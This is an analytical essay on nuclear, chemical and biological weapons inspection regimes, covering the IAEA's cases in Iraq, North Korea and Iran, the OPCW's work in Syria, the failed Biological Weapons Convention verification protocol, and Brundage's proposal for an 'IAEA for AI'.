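No state has a veto on the Board. A simple majority can find that a member has broken its safeguards agreement, even if that member is an ally of a great power. The Soviet Union, which had refused to give up its veto over punishment in 1946, could accept this because the Board can impose few penalties itself. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* notes that enforcement belongs to states and the Security Council. The Council's five permanent members, which are also the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, still have vetoes there.

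## Iraq, North Korea and Iran: nuclear inspection when a state stops cooperating

Iraq, North Korea and Iran each broke their safeguards agreements while they were parties to the NPT. To stop such a violation, inspectors must find evidence (detection), the IAEA's Board must decide whether it amounts to non-compliance (judgement), and states must respond (enforcement). NTI leaves the Board's decision out of its measure of how well inspection works. But the Board's members are governments, and they have sometimes put off deciding for a long time after inspectors reported a problem.

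### Why inspectors missed Iraq's programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors checked its declared nuclear material from the 1970s. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium. Its main method used huge electromagnets to separate the isotopes. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned it as too expensive, so exporting countries gave the equipment little attention.

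Iraq did some of the work at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors visited about twice a year. They went to the buildings where Iraq had declared nuclear material, and the accounts for that material balanced. Routine inspections gave them no right to enter the buildings next door. The agency could have asked for a special inspection, but it needed grounds for suspicion, and governments did not yet routinely give it intelligence. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also prepared to make one bomb from the highly enriched uranium in inspected reactor fuel before inspectors could react. The Gulf War interrupted this plan in January 1991.

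Security Council Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire that April, required Iraq to declare its nuclear-weapons material and give it up. IAEA inspectors, working with a new UN commission, could now go to undeclared sites. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. In July, the IAEA Board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement. In September, Iraqi forces held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand back documents about the weapons programme.

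Inspectors had failed for a decade to detect Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Judgement and enforcement then came quickly, but only because a military coalition had already defeated Iraq after it invaded Kuwait. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the Security Council would treat a violator that had not started a war.

In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway, and their own searches later found no revived programme.

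### The Additional Protocol

After the discoveries in Iraq, the Board began in 1992 to ask states for the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. The old rule, known as Code 3.1, had required the design only about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The larger change was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which added to inspectors' powers in several ways:

- The state must also declare its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research, its factories for items such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site.
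- Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working.
- They can wipe surfaces for dust. A few particles of enriched uranium can reveal work that ended years earlier.
- The state may cover equipment or restrict a route to protect commercial or military secrets, but it must still let inspectors answer the question that brought them.

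Under these rules, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have walked into the neighbouring buildings. But the Protocol is a separate agreement, and a state that has accepted ordinary safeguards may decline it. The IAEA counted more than 140 states with a protocol in force by 2025. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt were among those that had not signed. Iran signed in December 2003 but never brought its protocol into force, so it remained free to stop applying the terms. A state with something to hide is the most likely to refuse, though refusing may attract attention. In states without the Protocol, the agency generally concludes only that nobody has diverted declared material, not that there is no undeclared material.

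### North Korea and the right to leave

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992, nearly five years after the treaty's deadline. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. Some plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so chemists can work out when a sample was last purified. The results pointed to several operations over about three years and suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, though inspectors could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

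American satellite photographs showed two sites that might hold the missing waste. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea called them military sites and refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The agency had detected the problem and ruled on it less than a year after its first inspection.

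The Council then did little. Resolution 825, adopted in May with China abstaining, called on North Korea to reconsider and to comply with its safeguards agreement, but set no penalty for refusing. China did not want sanctions against a neighbour and ally. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war, and it had artillery within range of Seoul. In terms of the compliance condition, inspectors had raised the chance of detection, p, but the loss after detection, L, was small because the states that could impose it feared the consequences for themselves.

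The United States negotiated instead, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors make the measurements that could have settled how much plutonium it had produced. That October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor, its reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze. In return, an American-led consortium was to build two power reactors and deliver 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. North Korea did not have to resolve the dispute over its past plutonium production until a significant part of the reactor project was complete.

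The Framework stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, which the Security Council had not managed to do, though critics saw it as a reward for breaking the rules. The Framework collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in October 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. The consortium stopped the oil shipments, and in December North Korea removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors.

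On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. The withdrawal clause requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of that in 1993. Many governments disputed this, but nobody has the authority under the treaty to settle such a dispute. The treaty also does not require a state to correct its violations before it leaves, or to return what it acquired as a member. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February. The Council could still have imposed sanctions, because its power to do so comes from the UN Charter and extends to states outside the NPT. It imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

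North Korea has kept the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors out since 2009, according to *UN Nuclear Watchdog Voices "Serious Concern" As North Korea Expands Uranium Enrichment* (Birchall, 2026). The agency now mostly monitors the country from a distance. In November 2026 Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, reported that North Korea had finished the outside of a new extension to an enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

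### Iran and the 2015 deal

Wasil and colleagues recount that inspectors also missed Iran's secret nuclear work until an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed it in 2002. IAEA inspections then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The Board acted more slowly than it had with North Korea. Britain, France and Germany were trying to negotiate a halt to enrichment, and the Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. It referred the case to the Security Council the following February, according to MyJoyOnline. Iran had been applying the Additional Protocol provisionally since 2003 but stopped that same month, so the referral reduced the agency's access.

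Russia and China voted for UN sanctions between 2006 and 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium. In 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The NPT sets no limit on enrichment, so the deal capped Iran's at 3.67%. Iran also agreed to keep only a small stockpile of enriched uranium, to apply the Additional Protocol again and to open its centrifuge workshops to monitoring. In return, the other governments would lift sanctions. Negotiators wanted Iran to need about a year to make enough material for a bomb if it abandoned the deal. The IAEA (2025) put the yearly cost of the extra verification under the deal at €10.4 million, of which €4.6 million came from voluntary contributions.

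The deal also included a procedure, known as snapback, that kept permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to protect Iran from renewed UN sanctions. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

The deal's weakness was that it was a political commitment that no participant had to ratify, and the United States left it in 2018. The Trump administration objected that it did too little to restrict Iran's nuclear programme and ignored its missiles and its part in regional conflicts. Other critics doubted that inspectors could rule out secret work. But the IAEA had verified that Iran was complying, and Iran continued to comply for a time after the United States reimposed sanctions. It began to exceed the limits as the sanctions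 tightened. Iran had accepted the limits in return for sanctions relief and broke them after losing it, so this failure had little to do with detection.

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. After that, what the IAEA could see depended increasingly on events outside its control. Most of the information below comes from the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Information on the months after June 2025 comes from Newsday's description of the agency's February 2026 report.

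| Period | What inspectors could check | What they could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| February 2006 – January 2016 | Declared sites and uranium stocks | Whether Iran had undeclared sites |
| January 2016 – February 2021 | Declared sites, centrifuge workshops and other places under the Additional Protocol | The full history of work at undeclared sites |
| February 2021 – June 2025 | Declared sites and uranium stocks | Number of centrifuges; designs of planned reactors; whether Iran had undeclared sites |
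| June 2025 – February 2026 | Undamaged sites, at least once each, except an unfinished power plant | Condition of bombed sites; size and location of the enriched uranium stockpile |
| Since the attack of February 2026 | The Bushehr nuclear power plant | Status of all other declared sites and material |

### The finding of June 2025 and the strikes

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which Grossi sent to the Board on 31 May, concludes that three undeclared sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, had been part of an undeclared programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It also concludes that Iran had not credibly explained the nuclear material there. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance because of this past work and Iran's refusal to explain it. The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Israel began bombing Iranian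 nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June.

The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but they also led the agency to withdraw its inspectors for their safety, and it has not been able to check Iran's enriched uranium since. Just before the strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, of which it had verified 432.9 kg. By the agency's measure, this is enough for ten weapons if Iran enriches it further. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant just before the strikes, and the strikes prevented the agency's first visit.

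On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, which replied that a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps for bringing inspectors back. But Britain, France and Germany had already triggered snapback, the process for restoring UN sanctions, in August, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council*. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution on Iran, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

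Grossi attended talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026 to advise on verification. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped its work there. It has since returned only to Bushehr. A deal in June briefly halted the fighting but collapsed within weeks, according to Infokava's *Iran in Doha* (2026), and mediators were still struggling in early December.

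### Referral and veto in 2026

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after finding it in non-compliance. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed the resolution. In their joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026), they acknowledge that the Board had repeatedly delayed a report that the IAEA Statute requires, and argue that Iran used the extra time to reduce its cooperation further. The history supports them, but Iran also restricted access after the 2006 referral and the November 2025 resolution, so neither patience nor pressure has reliably secured access for inspectors.

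Eight days after the referral, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the panel of experts meant to monitor the renewed sanctions. Both governments hold that the sanctions lapsed permanently in October 2025, as The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) explains. The snapback procedure had renewed the sanctions without being subject to a veto, but it could not provide people to monitor them. The Council's sanctions committee on Iran had not met in the year since its revival, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*.

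Grossi told the Council on 27 October that remote monitoring had found no sign of Iran rebuilding the bombed sites, but that nothing could replace access. Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* reports that he also urged a return to the Cairo agreement. In November the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material.

Iranian officials say that inspection did not protect them. Mohammad Eslami, who heads Iran's nuclear programme, argued in late November that the agency cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). An Iranian parliamentary spokesman more bluntly called continued membership of the NPT "meaningless" (Tehran Times, *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*). Members of parliament were still debating withdrawal in November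 (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

An American envoy answered that IAEA inspectors have worked throughout the war in Ukraine, which she called a worse and more constant war zone. Fighting alone need not keep inspectors out, but Ukraine wants them there. Iran's complaint also has some merit, because admitting inspectors benefits a state partly by reassuring its rivals, and that benefit shrinks if the rivals bomb inspected plants anyway. But Iran had refused for years to explain its undeclared material, so its rivals had reason not to feel reassured.

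### Did the agency fail, or did its members?

The case that the agency failed is strongest for Iraq before 1991, where inspectors missed a large nuclear programme partly housed at a site they visited. Governments share the blame, because they had insisted on narrow routine inspections and had not shared their intelligence. If David Fischer is right that the rules already allowed the agency to look further, the agency deserves more of the blame. In Iran, an opposition group detected the hidden nuclear work in 2002, although inspectors then established much of what had happened.

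North Korea best supports the opposite reading. Inspectors found the discrepancy in a few grams of plutonium, the Board ruled within weeks of North Korea refusing access, and the Security Council imposed no penalty. The four governments that proposed Iran's referral take a similar view of that later case, saying that Grossi and his staff had done their job and that the Board should now do its own. But the Board is part of the agency, so its delay was a failure of the agency as well as of the governments on the Board.

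Members did act on Iran. They imposed sanctions, negotiated a deal, abandoned it and bombed the country twice. But they never settled on a response from which Iran could tell what it would gain by complying and lose by refusing. The United States withdrew the reward in 2018 while Iran was complying, and attacked in 2026 while talks were under way. An inspection agency cannot correct this inconsistency in how its members respond.

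These cases are also a biased sample, because each became famous when something went wrong. In 2025 inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field, and the agency drew conclusions about 179 states, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). NTI suggests judging the wider system by how many states have acquired nuclear weapons since it began. North Korea is the only state to have built them after joining the NPT. That is a good record, but as the previous section explained, many parties would have stayed non-nuclear anyway.

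### Brundage on an "IAEA for AI"

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* during the strikes on Iran in June 2025. He supports the idea of such an agency and thinks chips may be easier to track than nuclear material, since the most advanced ones depend on a single manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, and a single maker of the necessary machines, ASML in the Netherlands. The agency would need access to the largest data centres and enough credibility for rival governments to believe its findings. But he argues that the IAEA largely had both in Iran, and "bombs are still falling". Inspection can support rules that governments already want, such as keeping AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons, but it cannot settle what to do about a state that rejects the rules.

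Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment far more easily than they could tell whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb, and the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about whether they had. An AI agency might likewise track the ten largest data centres but not the thousandth, or fail to notice that a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up its research.

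Brundage somewhat overstates the access that inspectors had in June 2025, since Iran had closed its centrifuge workshops to them more than four years earlier. The years from 2016 to 2018 support his point better. Inspectors had their widest access then and confirmed that Iran was complying, but the deal still collapsed because one government no longer wanted it. Brundage himself thinks it plausible that keeping the deal would have prevented the crisis.

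Brundage thinks the greatest difference between the nuclear and AI cases is time. The 2015 deal aimed to give governments about a year to respond if Iran tried to build a nuclear weapon. With AI, he thinks a dangerous change might take months, but could conceivably take hours or even seconds. He hopes that trustworthy AI auditors could help inspectors keep up. Such auditors might speed up detection, but the IAEA's Board took fifteen months after making its finding to report Iran to the Security Council.

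## Chemical and biological weapons: one treaty with an agency, one without

The IAEA needed North Korea's consent to search two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which states finished negotiating in 1992, has a stronger rule that no party may refuse a search requested by another. The convention bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. It entered into force on 29 April 1997 and has its own agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), modelled on the IAEA. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 26 March 1975, bans weapons made from germs and toxins but has no inspectors. Almost every state belongs to both treaties, so comparing them gives some idea of what an agency adds.

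### Declarations and inspections

A new party to the chemical convention has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons and any plants that have made them since 1946. It must also report on civilian plants that handle chemicals on any of three lists, called schedules.

| List | Example | Main peaceful use | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Almost none beyond research | Banned |
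| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Banned since 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a choking gas of the First World War | Plastics | Exports need an end-use certificate |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the reporting rules for Schedule 2 chemicals. Each year a party reports how much of each chemical it produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and breaks the trade figures down by country. The OPCW can therefore compare one state's reported exports with another's reported imports.

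In a routine inspection, inspectors compare a plant's declaration with its records and equipment and look for signs that it has made Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections for 2025 and 210 for 2026, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025). Roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so at that rate inspectors would visit the average plant about once in 25 years, though they visit riskier plants more often. The agency relies on national laws to make companies report, but 62 of the 193 parties have only partial laws or none.

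Routine inspections cover only declared plants. For any other site, the convention lets a party that suspects another of cheating request a challenge inspection. The OPCW gives the accused state as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. The agency's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority (31 votes). The accused state may cover equipment and negotiate over what inspectors see, and it can keep them out of the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country.

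No party has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that does so risks its reputation if inspectors find nothing, and may have to reveal intelligence to tell them where to look. A violator could move a small stock within four and a half days and then benefit from a clean report. The accused state could also retaliate with a request of its own. States can use milder procedures, as Benin, Chad and Mauritania did in 2025 when they used the convention's consultation article to ask Sudan about alleged chemical attacks.

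The record suggests that challenge inspections have gone unused more because governments are reluctant to request them than because the threat of one deters cheating. Britain has accused Russia of a series of violations since 2018, including a nerve-agent attack on British soil, and has still not asked for a search of a Russian site. The United States weakened the procedure further in 1998 with a law that lets its president refuse any inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty allows no such refusal.

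### Destroying the stockpiles

Eight states declared chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors watched the destruction of these weapons until 7 July 2023, when a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last American munition. The weapons destroyed totalled 72,304.34 metric tonnes, according to OPCW (2023).

The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons eleven years after the final deadline of April 2012, and Russia was five years late. The other parties penalised neither country. The delays fit Chayes and Chayes's argument that many breaches happen because the task is difficult. The research service of the US Congress reported that the estimated cost of the American programme had risen by 80% to $23.7 billion, partly because of new environmental rules and the poor condition of the weapons (CRS, 2002).

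The convention does not account for the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes. Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of the American stockpile in 1985, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts. The convention added a duty to eliminate stockpiles entirely, extended that duty to states such as India, Albania and Libya, and provided inspectors whom both sides could believe.

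### What members gain and outsiders lose

A state with a chemical industry loses trade if it stays outside the treaty. According to Federal Register (1999), the US government's official journal, parties had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties after 28 April 2000. When exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to non-parties, they had to require end-use certificates, in which the buyer states what the goods are for. The Schedule 2 ban took effect after a three-year delay, which gave states time to join before they lost any trade. The Montreal Protocol had already used trade limits in a similar way.

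Membership also provides a kind of insurance, because a party that suffers or fears a chemical attack can ask the others for detectors, protective equipment and training. By November 2025, Ukraine had received 90 advanced detection units under this provision, and 120 Ukrainian experts had attended in-person courses on collecting samples for investigations. The money came from a voluntary fund that had raised €6.5 million. Under another article, members promise to cooperate in peaceful chemistry, which matters more to poorer states. In the year to November 2025, the OPCW held 106 training and similar events for 2,591 people.

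The four states still outside the Chemical Weapons Convention are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan (Rozei 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*). Israel signed the convention in 1993 but never ratified it. Egypt has long refused to join unless Israel gives up its nuclear weapons. For both governments, security concerns have outweighed the lost trade.

### The Senate vote of 1997

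The trade ban's political use was clearest in the United States. President George H. W. Bush's administration signed the convention in January 1993, but the Senate had not approved it by April 1997, days before it was due to enter into force. If the Senate refused, American companies would face restrictions that the negotiators had designed for hostile states. *Industry strongly supports CWC*, a Clinton White House briefing sheet, cites a Chemical Manufacturers Association estimate that the restrictions would put $600 million of sales a year at risk.

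The association's president, Fred Webber, wrote to urge an early vote and put the industry's exports at $60 billion, according to FAS's *Business backs the CWC*. The threatened sales were therefore only about 1% of exports, but the industry that stood to lose them was organised and had little to fear from inspection. In testimony reproduced in FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*, Webber told senators that companies had at first shared many of the critics' worries, especially about trade secrets. He said they had then helped to write the inspection rules and tested them repeatedly.

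Opponents used the chemical industry's interest in the treaty as an argument against it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggests that companies supported the treaty because they hoped to sell more chemicals to countries like Iran. The conservative think tank also called the clause on peaceful cooperation "Poison for Peace", comparing it to the nuclear assistance of the 1950s.

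On 24 April the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, according to CRS's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Approval took 67 votes, so eight switched votes would have defeated it. The prospect of lost exports may have swayed that many senators, but so may other things. The Senate attached 28 conditions, and Clinton promised Majority Leader Trent Lott in writing that the United States would be ready to withdraw if other countries abused the cooperation clauses. The United States had also already decided to destroy its chemical weapons. In terms of the joining condition, the net cost of joining was low, so a modest exclusion cost could matter. The episode does not show that a trade loss of 1% would persuade a government to give up a weapon it wanted to keep.

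### Syria under Assad

Syria had chemical weapons and joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of force. On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. The United States prepared airstrikes, and Russia helped arrange for Syria to disarm instead. Syria joined the convention on 14 September. Two weeks later, the Security Council made the disarmament plan binding in Resolution 2118.

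Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. Ships removed them in 2014, during a civil war, and other states destroyed them. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. But the declaration was incomplete. Syria had listed 26 locations, and the agency came to suspect more than 100 others. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that the agency has raised 26 questions about the declaration since 2014, and that Syria had resolved only seven of them by May 2026.

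Government forces also continued their attacks, dropping sarin on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine on Douma in 2018. The United States responded to each with airstrikes. Chlorine was a particular problem for disarmament because it is an ordinary industrial chemical that no government could give up entirely. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions over earlier attacks. That November, Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint UN–OPCW inquiry that had been identifying the attackers, which ended the inquiry.

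The OPCW's members could work around that veto because no state has one in their conference. In 2018 they voted to create an investigation team within the agency. *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition*, an opinion article by Abdulghany, the head of a Syrian human rights group, describes what followed. In April 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Latamneh in March 2017. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks and its remaining weapons, and to correct its original declaration, but Syria did none of these things.

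In April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office in the agency. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, and Russia, China and Iran voted against, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Syria was the first member to receive this penalty. It could still attend meetings and submit documents, and all its duties remained. Its government had survived two rounds of American airstrikes and had little reason to disarm just to regain its voting rights, and the suspension produced no cooperation for more than three years.

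### Syria after Assad

Rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024. The new government wanted better relations with the West and had no reason to protect its predecessor's secrets. In February 2025, Fernando Arias became the first OPCW Director-General to visit Damascus, and inspectors began visiting suspected sites the next month. They found that Assad's officials had deliberately left important parts of the programme out of the declaration.

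In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in Syria. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the rockets included the type used at Ghouta. Syria amended its declaration in June. In August inspectors verified that 42 empty aerial bombs had been destroyed, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under OPCW supervision since 2014, according to the UN's *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). In November Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that inspectors had found more equipment probably connected with the chemical weapons programme, and that Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

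The work has been difficult even with a cooperative government. Regional fighting forced inspectors to leave for several weeks in the spring of 2026, and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria had reported them. Israeli airstrikes on suspected weapons sites have complicated the search for what remains. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Arms Control Today that he did not expect ever to have a completely accurate declaration.

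The Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. DW reports that 67 states sponsored the decision and that the Council adopted it by consensus. The 2021 decision had required Syria to meet all three demands first, but 19 of the 26 questions were still open. The conference had made the early restoration possible with OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the Council take account of partial progress and stated that this set no precedent. Restoring the rights early rewarded a government for opening its sites, which is when a reward is most useful, but it also gives future violators some reason to expect members to relax their conditions. AP (2026) notes that the day before the Council's decision, the United States had announced that it would remove Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, which was probably a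 far more valuable reward than a vote.

Syria partly disarmed in 2013 because of a threat of force, and it became more open later because its government changed. The OPCW did not cause the threat or the change of government, but it was ready to make use of them. It verified the removal of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals during a war and kept a list of what Syria had not accounted for, which gave inspectors a starting point eleven years later.

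### Money and independence

The OPCW depends on its members both to fund investigations and to start them. Arias told them in 2025 that his staff had no authority to take up a matter on their own. Ukraine, for example, has asked the agency to identify chemicals found on the battlefield, and laboratories have confirmed a riot-control agent, which the convention forbids as a method of warfare. But Ukraine did not ask in those requests who had used it. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered in November 2026, Britain called for the OPCW to identify those responsible.

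The removal of the first Director-General, José Bustani of Brazil, showed how much influence a large funder can have. Bustani had been trying to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the Bush administration was building a case against Iraq. According to CRS, the administration led the effort to remove him. American officials accused him of mismanagement and warned that the United States, which paid about 22% of the budget, might stop paying. In April 2002 members voted him out by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, less than two years after reappointing him unanimously. An international labour tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful. The vote does not show how many governments voted out of fear of losing American money, but Bustani could hardly have lost his post without American pressure.

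Late payment can weaken the agency even without such a campaign. In 2025, payment delays, including by major contributors, forced the OPCW to spend its whole reserve, which covers about five weeks of work. In November 2026, about €20 million, a quarter of that year's budget, was still unpaid, and the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff to pause operations from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). She also warned that planned operations would halt from 1 January if the money did not arrive (Kommersant, 2026).

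### A ban without inspectors

The biological convention has no inspectorate because its negotiators thought they could do without one. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. American and British officials considered germs unreliable on the battlefield and thought nuclear weapons would deter biological attacks. They also doubted that inspectors could tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory, and the Soviet Union opposed foreign inspections on its territory. Dropping verification allowed negotiators to finish the treaty quickly, in 1972.

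A party to the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of breaking it can consult that party or complain to the Security Council, where a veto can block any response. Since 1987 parties have also been supposed to report each year on their high-security laboratories, defence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks, but many do not. Wasil and colleagues describe a support unit of three people that helps with these reports.

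The Soviet Union ratified the treaty and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. From 1973 Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, developed and produced germs for weapons. Wasil and colleagues put its workforce at more than 50,000 and report that it prepared some of these germs for delivery by intercontinental missile. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and nobody had the right to go and check. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

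Wasil and colleagues attribute this failure to the lack of verification. Later events partly support them. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites by agreement and left convinced that the programme was for weapons, despite their hosts' denials. But they knew where to look because Pasechnik had told them. UN inspectors in Iraq had some of the widest search powers ever granted, and they still needed four years, until 1995, to make Iraq admit that it had produced biological agents, partly by tracing large imports of the nutrients used to grow bacteria. Without a defector, Biopreparat might have hidden its purpose from routine visitors for a long time.

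### The protocol that failed in 2001

After the Cold War, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections to it. A group of experts began studying possible methods in 1992, and a second group began negotiating a protocol in 1995. By 2001 the chairman's draft was about 200 pages long. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, allowed randomly chosen visits to them, and provided for investigations when one party accused another. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001, and because the group worked by consensus, the negotiations ended.

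Ambassador Donald Mahley, who announced the decision, argued that the protocol would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts" in sites it had no duty to declare. The United States also feared that visits would expose company secrets and its own defences against biological attack. Inspections could be both too weak and too intrusive, because visits could fail to catch a careful cheat and still reveal a company's production strain to a competitor. In that case, honest states would bear most of the burden.

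Supporters of the protocol replied that inspections can deter cheating without being certain to detect it. A state that had to keep its prohibited work out of every declared site would have higher costs and involve more people who might reveal it. Mahley's standard would also have ruled out the nuclear and chemical treaties, since inspections under both can miss undeclared sites.

American defence research gave both sides some support. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that Pentagon contractors had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment, to see how easily a terrorist could do it. They grew only harmless bacteria. The exercise suggested that a small plant was easy to hide, as Mahley had argued. It also showed why outsiders might want inspections, because from a distance such defensive work looks much like preparation for an attack.

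The convention still has no inspectors. In December 2022 the parties set up a new working group, whose subjects include compliance and verification. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, ahead of a review conference due by 2027. It too decides by consensus, and in December 2024 its members failed to agree even on two modest bodies, one to review new science and one to coordinate assistance. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how this would work.

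### The agency or the weapons

The chemical convention has the better record, partly because of the OPCW and partly because of timing. States wrote the biological ban during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors, and completed the chemical ban after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Russia then destroyed about 40,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons under inspection. If the OPCW had existed in 1972, the Soviet Union would probably not have joined, and inspectors would have had no access to Soviet plants.

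Chemical weapons are also easier to count. An army needs tonnes of them, made from ingredients that companies buy and sell in bulk, so inspectors can learn something from customs records and stock figures. Bacterial stocks are harder to track because bacteria multiply. With unlimited nutrients, one gram of a strain that doubles every half hour would become about a tonne after 20 doublings, or ten hours. An inspector who compared the opening and closing stock would learn almost nothing, and a state could destroy its whole stock before a visit and regrow it from a vial.

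The chemical and drug industries also had different interests. American chemical companies stood to lose exports if their government stayed out of the treaty, and they could hide a secret process behind a screen while an inspector checked for banned products. A drug company's most valuable secret may be the organism itself, which an inspector would want to sample. A ban on trade in germs would also have put little pressure on countries outside the treaty, because a laboratory needs only a tiny starting sample and much of the equipment has ordinary uses.

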